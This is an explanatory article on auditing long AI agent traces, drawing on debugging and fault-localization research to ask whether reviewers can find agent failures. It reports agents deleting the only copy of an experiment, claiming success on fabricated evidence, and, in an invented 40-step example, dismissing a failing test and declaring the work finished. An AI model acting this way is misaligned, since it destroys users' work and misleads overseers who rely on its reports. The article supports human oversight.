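# Can humans effectively audit long AI agent traces to find failures?

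## What is an agent trace, and what does auditing one involve?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer as well as write text. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs programs. A research agent may run experiments for days and then write a paper about them. Agents do much of this work with nobody watching, so people check what an agent did by reading its trace, the step-by-step record that the surrounding software keeps. They want to learn whether the agent finished the job, what went wrong if it didn't, and whether it did anything nobody asked for, such as deleting data or inventing results.

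Much oversight of AI agents is based on the assumption that a competent person who has the trace will find the failure in it. This assumption has some precedent, since programmers have long diagnosed faulty programs from logs and execution traces. But agent traces are often very long, and the person reading one often starts out knowing less than a programmer would.

### How a run produces a trace

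A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. During a run, the agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request. The model then outputs either a reply or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool.

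The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the record of this loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it to include everything from the run: outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Its basic unit is the step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of mistakes in 2,518 traces, breaks each step into a thought (the agent's reasoning text), an action (usually a tool call) and an observation (what the environment returned). A step can be two lines long or thousands, since one command may print an entire file.

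Other systems divide traces into steps differently. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a labelling tool that reads six trace formats. One format records only messages as steps, while others separate model calls, tool calls and handovers to another agent, so step counts from different systems are not strictly comparable. A common standard is still in draft. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, requires a name for each recorded operation and recommends fields such as token counts. It makes the text of messages optional, so a trace can follow the conventions and still lack the messages a reviewer would want to read.

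Traces can also be nested, because an agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent that runs its own loop. In Anthropic's documented design for its Claude software, the sub-agent's tool calls and results stay inside the sub-agent, and the parent receives only the final message. A reviewer who reads only the parent's trace therefore sees a short report, even if the sub-agent took a hundred steps.

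*Transect*, by Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, describes one such run, in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. The harness compacted the lead agent's context eight times, which means it shortened or summarised earlier material when the prompt grew too long for the model to take in at once. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

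That is a long trace, though not the longest. At the short end, the runs Rahman and colleagues collected average 10 steps on a bioinformatics benchmark, 28 on software repairs and 33 on terminal tasks, with a maximum of 200. Even a trace with few steps can contain a lot of text. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. In *TrajLong* (2026), a collection of training data, coding traces average about 83,000 tokens and search traces 66,000, each about the length of a short novel. Of the 1,170 research-agent traces in *IdeaTrail* (2026), 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens and the longest has about 256,000, although a third of the total volume is structured data around the messages.

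Some runs are very large. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often "many millions of tokens" each. Pilditch and colleagues mention evaluations that produce billions of tokens.

### Failure and fault

Engineers distinguish a failure from its cause. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never affect the service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a wording that reflects the need for someone to decide what counts as the cause.

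For agents, a failure is an observable bad outcome or behaviour, and the fault is the decision in the run that led to it. Agents often make mistakes without failing, so a reviewer who spots a mistake has not necessarily found a failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents on terminal tasks and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error.

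A good final result does not show that the run went well either. Rahman and colleagues report a run that the benchmark counted as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the experiment.

Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on the standard used to judge it, and that standard may be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research results. A researcher then found several defects in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the defects fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%, so many of the recorded failures had not been the agent's fault.

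### A 40-step example

In the invented run below, a user asks a coding agent to add a monthly sales report to a shop's accounting software. The specification requires the report to include all orders from the start date up to and including the end date.

| Steps | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | The agent lists the project's files and reads the existing report code. |
| 6 | The agent opens the specification. Its reasoning text describes the report as covering orders *before* the end date. |
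| 7–30 | The agent writes the report, along with tests of its own that also leave out the last day. Its tests pass. |
| 31 | The agent runs the project's full test suite. Of 212 tests, 211 pass. One fails: it expected 31 days of orders and got 30. |
| 32–39 | The agent's reasoning puts the failed test down to outdated sample data. It tidies the code and writes documentation. |
| 40 | The final message reports that the sales report is finished and working. |

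The failure is a report that omits a day of sales. The fault is the misreading at step 6.

Real runs are similar. The failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had a median length of 27 steps and a mean of 42. The mistake that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16, so the 25-step delay in the example is longer than usual but plausible. In one real case, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, the command failed without printing anything, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23. Ignored or forgotten requirements accounted for 14.9% of the deciding mistakes, and in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. The models date from 2025, and newer agents take on longer work.

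### Detecting, locating, explaining

Huo and colleagues divide trace analysis into determining whether the agent failed, why it failed, and when the failure became inevitable. A reviewer can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another.

To detect the failure in the example, the reviewer has to conclude that the report is wrong even though the agent calls it finished in its final message. The reviewer can do this by noticing a single failed test among 212 results and rejecting the agent's excuse for it, or by leaving the trace and running the report. Anthropic makes the same point with an agent that tells a customer a flight is booked. The outcome in that case is whether a reservation exists in the database.

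A reviewer can also catch the misreading at step 6 directly, but only with the specification at hand. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model read partial traces and flag runs that could no longer succeed. Where the agent had ignored a requirement, the model caught 3% of cases when it knew only the task's name and 22% when it also had the core requirements. A human reviewer without the specification would lack the same information.

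Locating the fault means tracing the problem from step 31, where it shows, back to step 6, where it began. The agent was right to run the full test suite at step 31. The two dozen steps before that don't reveal the error, because each is sensible if the report really should stop before the end date. The agent also made a mistake at step 32, where it could still have saved the run by taking the failed test seriously. Researchers usually choose the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is step 6.

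An explanation has to say how the misreading led to a missing day of sales, and preferably why the agent misread the sentence and then dismissed the test. The reason affects the remedy. If the specification was ambiguous, someone should rewrite it. If the agent habitually dismisses failed tests, a clearer specification will not help much, and the harness should perhaps prevent a run from ending while a test is failing. A reviewer could correctly identify step 6 and still get the explanation wrong, for instance by assuming that the agent never opened the specification.

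### Debugging and auditing

A programmer who is debugging usually knows that something has failed, because a user has complained, a test has failed, or the program has crashed. Huo and colleagues point out that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, while an agent can fail silently. Some research on agent traces still starts from a known failure. In *TrajAudit* (2026), which concerns coding agents, the diagnostician receives a trace already known to have failed, together with the test code and the test's output, and has to find the earliest decisive step and explain how it led to the failure.

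An auditor often has only the traces, perhaps thousands of them, and does not know whether any contains a failure. A programmer who had the failed test from the 40-step run would ask why the last day is missing and search for the code that handles dates. The auditor starts with a closing message that reports success and has no particular reason to think about dates. For all the auditor knows, the problem could be a deleted file or a faked result, or there could be no problem.

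The programmer also knows when to stop, because if a correction at step 6 makes the failed test pass, the diagnosis was probably right. An auditor who finds nothing has no such check, because a missed failure looks the same to them as a sound run. And if failures are rare, the auditor mostly reads sound runs, many of which contain odd-looking steps that the agent later corrected. So evidence that programmers can trace a known failure to its source is relevant to whether auditors can locate and explain a failure, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the failure in the first place.

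### Measuring a reviewer

A few standard measures describe how well an auditor detects failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain the failure an auditor is looking for, and the auditor flags 65 runs, 16 of which contain it.

- The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the failure: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of real failures that the auditor finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound runs that the auditor wrongly flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
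- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

This auditor is fairly good, but three out of four flags are false alarms because the base rate of failure is low. If half of the 1,000 runs contained the failure, the same recall and false-positive rate would yield 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 94%. Precision measured on a test set with many failures therefore tends to overstate how precise a reviewer will be where failures are rare. The AI model in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues reached 82% precision, with recall of 28.8% at best, on a sample in which half of the runs had failed.

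Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The correction matters most when one answer dominates. Two reviewers who each flag 20 of the 1,000 runs at random will agree on about 96% of them, because both leave nearly everything unflagged, but their kappa will be about 0. In a small trial by Huang and colleagues, two AI models gave the same answer to 91% of 22 questions about traces. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was 0.82. Rahman and colleagues' human annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first mistake.

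## How do programmers find a fault by hand?

Programmers usually start with a failure they can see and work from it towards the fault. For example, a user used `find`, a standard program for searching a computer's files, to look for files less than two days old and got one that was exactly two days old. The bug behind this failure is one of 27 real bugs in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017), a study of how practitioners debug.

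A programmer who receives this complaint first creates a few files with different dates and runs the command to reproduce the wrong result. The programmer then looks for what could have caused it. `find` should read "-2" as less than two days, "+2" as more than two and "2" as exactly two, but here it seems to have used "exactly". The function that distinguishes these cases reads the minus sign and moves a marker to the next character. But the program calls the function twice. On the second call the marker already points at the "2", so the function finds no minus sign and treats the number as "exactly two". To test this explanation, the programmer can put the marker back after the first call and run the command again.

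*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) studied 12 professional programmers, five of them through live-streamed recordings, as they worked on 17 debugging tasks. On average, the programmers spent 12% of their time reproducing the failure, 57% building a mental model of what was going wrong, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it. In 9 of the 17 tasks, they tried a fix and then had to go back to working out the cause.

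None of the 12 developers stated a formal hypothesis, although developers often describe debugging in interviews as a scientific process of stating and testing hypotheses. They started with vague guesses, such as that "something is wrong" with a function, and refined them as they explored the code. They also avoided learning more about the code than the bug required, because nobody can read everything in a large system.

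Programmers trace faults both backwards and forwards. In the study by Böhme and colleagues, 55 of 137 answers about crashes described reasoning backwards, since the place where a program crashes is a natural starting point. When the program ran but gave a wrong result, the most common approach (112 of 270 answers) was to start at a point where the execution was still correct and follow it forwards, because the wrong output can appear far from the fault.

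Many agent failures are of this kind. In the 40-step run, nothing crashes. A reviewer who reads the specification first and then follows the agent forwards will notice the misreading at step 6, whereas one who starts from the failed test has to work back through 25 steps. But reading forwards is slow in a long trace, and it is easier for people who know the material. Li and Coblenz found that developers mostly traced forwards in code they knew well and relied more on tracing backwards in unfamiliar code.

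### Slicing

Working backwards from a wrong result can save a lot of reading, because much of the program may not affect that result. In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) defined a slice as the statements that can affect the value of a chosen variable at a chosen point. If a program adds up a shop's sales and also counts its customers, the slice for the sales total leaves out the lines that only count customers. Weiser's first automatic slicer produced slices averaging 100 lines from a 380-line program.

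Weiser also tested whether programmers slice in their heads, in an experiment reported in full in 1982. Twenty-one experienced programmers each debugged three programs of 75 to 150 lines. They were given a description of each program and sample output that clearly showed the bug, which they found in 59 of 63 attempts. Weiser then showed them fragments of about ten statements, with the variables renamed, and asked which ones had appeared in the programs.

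The programmers recognised the slice that led to the bug in almost half the cases. They did about as well on blocks of neighbouring lines, and much worse on slices unrelated to the bug and on fragments made from every third or fourth statement. The lines of a slice are scattered through the program, so the programmers had probably put them together mentally while debugging. This evidence is indirect because it rests on what the programmers remembered afterwards, and it doesn't show that slicing made them better at finding bugs.

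Francel and Rugaber tested that more directly. They gave 17 final-year computer science students a program of about 200 lines in which two of the 16 output values were wrong, and asked them to write down each statement they checked. Four students kept almost entirely to the slice for the wrong values, though nobody had taught them to. These four took 15 minutes on average, and the others took 33. Afterwards all 17 marked the statements needed to compute the two wrong values, and the four made 9 errors on average while the others made 20. But the four may simply have been better programmers.

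A second experiment, with 20 beginners, tested this by teaching slicing to one group between two debugging sessions. In the second session, the trained group took 30 minutes and the other group took 65. The trained group had already been faster before the training, at 19 minutes against 31, though with so few people that difference could be chance. The training also gave them extra debugging practice. Slicing probably helped, but by less than 35 minutes.

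### How well professionals do

The study by Böhme and colleagues is a better guide to what skilled people can do. Eleven professional software engineers and one researcher worked through the 27 bugs, which came from `find` and the text-search program `grep`. The participants had not seen the code before, and the two programs total about 36,000 lines. For each bug, they received a short report, the source code, a working copy of the program and a test that failed because of the bug. They reported spending an average of 32 minutes diagnosing a bug and 16 minutes fixing it.

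The programmers largely agreed on their diagnoses. For most bugs, more than three quarters of the programmers independently named the same location as part of the explanation, and on average about 85% gave essentially the same diagnosis. Those who gave a different diagnosis were less confident, at 2.4 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7 for the others. A typical diagnosis referred to about ten statements in three or four separate places, so even when programmers agreed on a fault, it was seldom confined to a single line.

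The repairs were worse than the diagnoses. Of 290 patches, 97% passed the failing test, but the researchers judged only 63% correct when they reviewed them. More than half of the incorrect patches broke something that had worked before. This is fairly encouraging for auditing, since an auditor has to find and explain a fault but can often leave the repair to someone else. It also means that a correction that makes the failed test pass may still be wrong.

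Programmers in general would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Only 12 of the 89 engineers the researchers invited completed the study. In a pilot, five students who rated themselves advanced or expert in the programming language produced a total of five patches in a whole day. Four of the bugs were very difficult even for the professionals. In one, the program crashed far from where it had corrupted its own memory. Three of the four needed only a one-line fix, so the hard part was finding the line.

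### Running the program again

Programmers rarely debug by reading alone. Beller, Spruit and colleagues (2018) surveyed 176 developers for *On the Dichotomy of Debugging Behavior Among Programmers*. About 81% said they used a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows the values of its variables. About 72% said they examined log files, and the same share said they added print statements, lines of code that output values as the program runs.

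The researchers also recorded how 458 developers worked in their code editors. Only 29% of them started the debugger during the study, and about half of the debugging sessions lasted 40 seconds or less. The other 71% may still have debugged, because the recording software could not detect print statements and half of the developers took part for six days or less. Still, the figures suggest that everyday debugging consists largely of short experiments in which the programmer picks a value to look at, runs the program, and then picks another.

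In the sessions that Li and Coblenz observed, nearly every developer combined reading code with running it. One suspected from the code that a function was extracting a patient's ID wrongly, and used a debugger to confirm it. Another was looking for a deadlock (a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever) in an operating-system kernel of more than a million lines. This developer knew less than 5% of the code and spent 52 minutes running a test on older versions to find the change that had introduced the bug, instead of studying the code. A third had no access to the code behind a slow web page, had to "go by intuition", and did not solve the problem.

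Programmers also change the input. Some participants in the study by Böhme and colleagues altered the failing test until it passed, then compared the two executions to see where they diverged. Böhme and colleagues surveyed 180 people for an earlier report, *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, and 95% said they checked a patch by running the program again to try to reproduce the bug. Most had never used a slicing tool or a tool that ranks lines of code by suspiciousness.

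People can debug by reading alone. *Studying the Advancement in Debugging Practice of Professional Software Developers* (Perscheid, Siegmund and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1974 experiment in which 30 participants looked for a planted bug in a printed program they could not run. Source code determines what a program will do with any input, so a patient reader can work through other cases by hand. A trace, by contrast, records one execution and contains only what somebody decided in advance to record.

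### Logs and distributed traces

Programmers who maintain microservices, large applications built from many small programs that call each other over a network, are in the position most like an auditor's. They often cannot pause a live system to inspect it, so they depend on logs and on distributed traces, which record the path of a request from one service to the next. An industry survey, *No Free Lunch* (2021), counted the methods developers of such systems use to locate faults. Logging came up 28 times, monitoring tools (including distributed tracing) 20 times, remote debugging 5 times and local debugging 4 times. The survey describes the work as mostly manual, with engineers looking through logs and monitoring data on several platforms.

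How the tools present these records matters. *Fault analysis and debugging of microservice systems* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2021) compared debugging with plain logs, visualised logs and visualised traces. It concluded that engineers strongly need more intelligent trace analysis and visualisation, including guidance on which traces to explore and compare.

An interactive debugger can remove much of that searching, at least for bugs that can be reproduced on demand. *DDB* (2026) presents a debugger for programs that run on several machines at once. Nine people each tried to find the cause of three reproducible bugs, using a different tool for each bug, with a 20-minute limit. Everyone found the cause with the new debugger, while most attempts with existing tools failed. The sample is small and the study comes from the tool's developers, but the gap is large.

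Familiarity with the system helps too. In a study for *Revelio* (2021), a tool that suggests debugging queries, 20 systems and networking researchers took a five-hour tutorial on a distributed application and the test environment. They then had 30 minutes to diagnose each of several faults in the application. Someone who reads an agent's trace from an unfamiliar project has usually had no such introduction.

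### Debugging the 40-step run

A reviewer of the 40-step run has to debug both the code the agent wrote and the agent's decision to leave out the last day. The code is an ordinary program, so every technique above still works on it if someone has kept the project's files. The decision is harder to investigate because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions.

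| Technique | On the report's code | On the misreading at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Run the report, which omits the last day every time | Run the agent again, which may read the specification correctly this time |
| Trace backwards | Go from the missing day to the line that compares dates | Go from that line to the reasoning text at step 6, if the harness kept it |
| Inspect state | Print any variable at any point | Read what the harness recorded |
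| Change the input | Ask for a different end date | Reword the specification, run the agent many times and compare how often it fails |
| Check a correction | Fix the comparison and repeat the failed test | Correct step 6 and continue from there several times |

Slicing still partly works here. Starting from the failed test, the reviewer can search the trace for the end date, find the edit that introduced the comparison, and go from there to step 6. This means reading perhaps half a dozen steps closely instead of 40. But the reviewer needs the failed test to do this. Weiser's programmers, Francel and Rugaber's students and the professionals who debugged `find` and `grep` all started with a known symptom, which an auditor often lacks.

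The slice is also less trustworthy than it would be in a program. A statement outside a correctly computed program slice cannot affect the wrong value, so the programmer can safely ignore it. In an agent run, anything in the accumulated prompt could have influenced what the agent did next. Suppose the old report code, which the agent read in steps 1–5, also left out the last day. The agent may have misread the specification because it had just seen that code, or the resemblance may be a coincidence, and a reader can't tell which from the trace alone. Weiser found a similar problem in a short program for multiplying matrices, where every statement affected the result and almost every slice was therefore the whole program.

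The biggest loss is the quick experiment, because a single run of an agent can't reliably show whether a change fixed the fault. Suppose the agent misreads the specification in one run out of four. The reviewer suspects that the wording is ambiguous, rewrites the sentence, runs the agent once more and gets a correct report. This is weak evidence that the rewrite helped, because the old wording would have produced a correct report three times out of four. Ten correct reports in a row would be much better evidence, since the old wording would produce that result only about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

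The same problem makes it harder to establish which error was decisive. If a program behaves the same way every time, a programmer can correct the mistake and see whether the failure goes away. But correcting step 6 in an agent run only changes how likely the run is to succeed, so the reviewer has to repeat it several times to estimate the effect.

Ten repetitions of a 40-step run may be affordable, but ten of the paper-writing run with 79 sub-agents would take about 130 million tokens. Some runs also change the environment they started in. To repeat the run in which an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment, the reviewer would need a copy of the disk from before the deletion.

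## Has automated fault localization helped programmers?

The professionals who debugged `find` and `grep` needed about half an hour to diagnose each bug, so software that did part of the search could save a lot of time. Researchers have built hundreds of tools for this. A typical one takes a program that fails some of its tests and lists the program's lines from most to least suspicious, so the programmer can start at the top.

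Experiments with programmers have produced mixed results. In the most favourable one, professionals given an accurate list of suspected fault locations fixed bugs in less than half the time others needed. In several others, the list did not clearly save time, and in one it may have made people slightly worse at spotting faults. A tool that picks out suspicious steps in an agent's trace does much the same thing, so the reasons for these differences matter for auditing too.

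### How a tool ranks lines of code

The most prominent method, spectrum-based fault localization, is based on the idea that a line run mostly by failing tests is more likely to be faulty than one run mostly by passing tests. The tool runs all the tests, records which lines each test executes (the "spectrum"), and calculates a suspiciousness score for every line.

Tarantula and Ochiai are well-known formulas for the score. Let F be the number of failing tests and P the number of passing tests. For a given line, let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing tests that run it.

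- Tarantula score = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)
- Ochiai score = f / √(F × (f + p))

Both scores range from 0 to 1. Suppose a function that totals a shop's takings should add sales and subtract refunds, but the programmer wrote a plus sign for both. Test A contains one sale, B two sales, C a refund of £0, D a refund of £20 and E a refund of £30. Tests D and E fail. Test C also runs the faulty line, but it passes because adding zero gives the same total as subtracting it.

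| Line | What the line does | A | B | C | D | E | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the total to zero | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Converts euros to pounds | | | | | ✓ | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Checks whether the entry is a refund | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | For a refund, adds the amount (the fault) | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | For a sale, adds the amount | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 0 | 0 |
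| | Test result | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | | |

Both failing tests and one of the three passing tests run line 4, so its Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 and its Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. Tarantula ranks line 2 first because no passing test happens to run it, even though the currency conversion is correct. Ochiai ranks the faulty line first because its formula lowers the score of a line that some failing tests don't run.

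Neither formula can distinguish between lines that always run together. In the 40-step run, every test that produces a sales report runs both the comparison that drops the last day and the lines around that comparison. The scores could lead a programmer to the report code, but probably not to the comparison. A fault caused by missing code is even harder to locate, because the tool can only rank lines that exist.

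Dynamic slicing needs only one failing run. Unlike Weiser's original slices, a dynamic slice contains only the statements that affected a value in that run. For the wrong total in test D, the dynamic slice is lines 1, 3 and 4. *Programmers Should Still Use Slices When Debugging* compares dynamic slicing with statistical ranking on 37 real and 37 injected faults in C programs. On average, a programmer would have to examine 42 lines with dynamic slicing and 157 with the ranking. Checking the five top-ranked lines first, then switching to the slice, would reduce the average to 35. These figures are calculated and assume that the programmer will recognise the fault on reaching it.

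Delta debugging shrinks the input instead of the program. Suppose a program crashes on a file of 10,000 orders. The tool cuts the file in half, runs the program on each half and keeps a half that still causes the crash. If neither half does, it tries removing smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining order would prevent the crash. The programmer may end up with two orders that together crash the program. This is much easier to investigate than the full file, though the tool has not identified a faulty line. The method needs quick, repeatable runs, which are usually possible with ordinary programs but often not with agents.

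### Tetris and NanoXML

Researchers used to judge ranking tools mainly by how far down the list the fault appeared, and treated that position as a measure of the programmer's effort. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, pointed out that experiments on debugging tools over the previous 30 years had involved fewer than 100 developers in total. They set out to test whether people read such a list from the top, whether they recognise the fault when they reach it, and whether a better rank saves them work.

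The main experiment involved 24 graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. Each had two bugs to find and fix, with up to 30 minutes for each. The easier bug was in a 2,400-line version of Tetris, where a square block rose up the screen when the player tried to rotate it. The harder one was in NanoXML, a 4,400-line library for reading XML files, which rejected a valid file because it misread the name of a tag. One group had Tarantula's list for Tetris and ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other had the reverse. Clicking an entry in the list opened that line in the code editor.

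On average, the students with the list were a little faster on both bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. They took 12:42 (minutes and seconds) against 14:14 on Tetris, and 20:16 against 22:30 on NanoXML. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the list were significantly faster on Tetris, at 8:51 against 14:28. This result is tentative because the subgroup is small and Parnin and Orso formed it after seeing how people had performed. However, an earlier trial with 34 students had also shown a significant gain on Tetris, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

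Parnin and Orso expected the list to help more on the harder bug, where it could save more searching, but it didn't. Several students gave up on the NanoXML list after too many false leads, and one wrote that breakpoints were faster.

A follow-up with ten more students tested the effect of rank. All ten had the list for both bugs, but for one group Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault down from position 7 to 35 and the NanoXML fault up from 83 to 16. If rank mattered, this group should have been slower on Tetris and faster on NanoXML. It was slower on both (12:36 against 10:12 for Tetris, and 18:30 against 15:12 for NanoXML), but neither difference was significant. With about five people in each group, only a very large effect would have shown up. Four of the students also got around the Tetris fault's lower rank by opening the line that was now third in the list, which was in the same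 function.

Most of the students jumped around the list instead of reading it from top to bottom. In 37% of their moves they jumped more than one position, skipping ten positions on average, and they changed direction about ten times each. The exceptions were mostly students who solved neither task, who tended to go through the entries in order. The others used the list to check their own suspicions. On Tetris, for example, they looked for entries related to rotation or squares. Parnin and Orso calculated that a programmer who guessed the right search term, "colon" or "index", would have seen the NanoXML fault in the first five results, higher than the score alone ranked it.

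The list may have helped students correct the fault itself, a benefit that the times don't measure. Some students without the list stopped the Tetris block from rising by changing the rotation code, but didn't correct the actual fault, a wrong setting for the number of positions a square can take. No student who used the list to fix the fault proposed that kind of repair.

### Looking at the fault without recognising it

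The most important finding is that nine of the ten students who clicked on the faulty statement in the main experiment kept using the list afterward, for another ten minutes on average. Some of them may have understood the fault and wanted to rule out other causes; the logs recorded only clicks. But ten minutes is a long time to spend on confirmation in a 30-minute task, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmers recognize a fault on sight.

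*Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence. The study tracked the eyes of 21 programmers, most of them students, as they looked for memory bugs in three large programs. They had a bug report, the source code and up to 30 minutes per bug, but could not run anything. They named exactly the right line in about 18% of attempts. Those who failed had also looked at the faulty line but did not recognise it, while those who succeeded returned to it or spent longer on it.

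One of the bugs shows why a faulty line can look harmless. The line `free(seat_device);` releases a block of memory that the program no longer needs, which is usually correct. It was a fault here because that block held the only reference to a second block, so the program could never release the second block afterward. A reader who sees only this line can't tell that it is wrong, because the program creates the second block in another file.

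Some bugs also probably have no single correct location. In *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* (2012), Rößler argues that programmers can often fix a bug equally well in several places, and that experiments treat as correct only the place where somebody happened to make the recorded repair. The diagnoses in the study by Böhme and colleagues give this some support, since they usually spanned several places in the code. A tool that correctly marks one of those places may still leave the programmer to work out most of the explanation.

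### Later experiments

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 207 participants and 17 debugging tasks. The tool's list of suspect lines tended not to make debugging more efficient. The researchers tracked what participants focused on and found that those who scanned the code only briefly at the start tended to debug inefficiently. When participants later inspected the flagged lines, they usually just skimmed them. The researchers concluded that the tool may even slightly weaken people's ability to detect faults. The list may have discouraged participants from reading enough of the code to judge the flagged lines.

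The participants in that experiment were third-year students, and the programs were standard algorithms such as quicksort, none longer than 500 lines. A person can read a program of that size from beginning to end, so a tool could save them little searching.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, used a more realistic setting and got a much better result. They recruited 36 professional developers from two Chinese outsourcing companies and chose 16 real bugs from four open-source projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Each developer had four bugs to fix and was given a failing test and all the passing tests for each, but no bug descriptions.

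The researchers simulated two fault localization tools rather than testing a real one. They shuffled the statements that ran during the tests, then placed the faulty one by hand. Each tool showed only ten statements, and the faulty one was always in the first five for the "accurate" tool and in the last five for the "mediocre" tool. Twelve developers used each tool and twelve used neither. Those given a list didn't know how accurate it was.

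| | Accurate list | Mediocre list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

The differences in time were all statistically significant, including the one between the accurate and the mediocre list. One of the bugs was in a statistics function that divided a whole number by two and lost the remainder. All three developers without a list failed to fix it. One of them correctly suspected a loss of precision, but the failing test ran too many arithmetic operations for the developer to tell which one caused it. The three developers with the accurate list fixed the bug in about 7, 8 and 16 minutes.

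Like Parnin and Orso's students, these developers did not get an explanation of the bugs from the list. Instead, 23 of the 24 who had a list opened the first few entries, set breakpoints there, ran the failing test and looked at the values of the variables. One developer who fixed the division bug used the list to choose where to pause the program, and saw in the debugger a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

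These figures show how much a good list helps, but not how often a real tool produces one. The fault was always among the list's ten entries, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a tool whose accuracy, like that of real tools, varies from bug to bug. A developer who has learned that the list is sometimes useless might trust it less, or waste time on it when it is wrong.

*Understanding the use of spectrum-based fault localization* (de Souza, Lauretto and colleagues, 2023) tested a real tool without changing where it ranked the faults. Each of 26 students at Brazilian universities looked for one bug with the tool and one without it, in programs of 10,000 and 17,000 lines. The tool ranked the faulty lines only 18th and 31st. Even so, 12 participants (46%) found the bug with the tool, compared with 5 (19%) without it. Those who found it with the tool took 22% less time on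 average, but this difference was not significant. The tool also led more participants to inspect the faulty line, including some who never worked out what was wrong with it.

About half of these participants saw a list of methods (named blocks of code that each perform one task) instead of single lines. The faulty methods ranked fifth and first, much higher than the faulty lines, but the type of list made no significant difference. Most participants said the tool gave them a place to start. A low rank for the exact line may matter little if the list still leads people to the right part of the program.

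### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Lines in each program | Rank of the faulty line | Effect of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Orso | 24 students | 2,400 and 4,400 | 7 and 83 | Faster only for strong performers on the easier bug |
| Xie and colleagues | 207 students | At most 500 | Varied | No faster, perhaps slightly worse at detecting faults |
| Xia and colleagues | 36 professionals | 22,000 to 96,000 | 1–5 or 6–10 | More bugs fixed, in much less time |
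| De Souza and colleagues | 26 students | 10,000 and 17,000 | 18 and 31 | More bugs found, in about the same time |

Part of the explanation is probably that people read only the start of a list. In the experiment with professionals, 18 of the 24 developers who had a list went through the first five entries in order, but only 8 followed the order as far as the sixth. Xia and colleagues argue that this explains the puzzling result about rank in the 2011 experiment. Moving a fault from position 83 to 16 improves its rank, but both positions are beyond the point where most people stop reading.

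The size of the program also matters. A list of ten lines saves a few minutes of reading in a sorting routine and perhaps hours in a library of 85,000 lines. The two experiments with the largest programs are the two in which more people found or fixed the bug.

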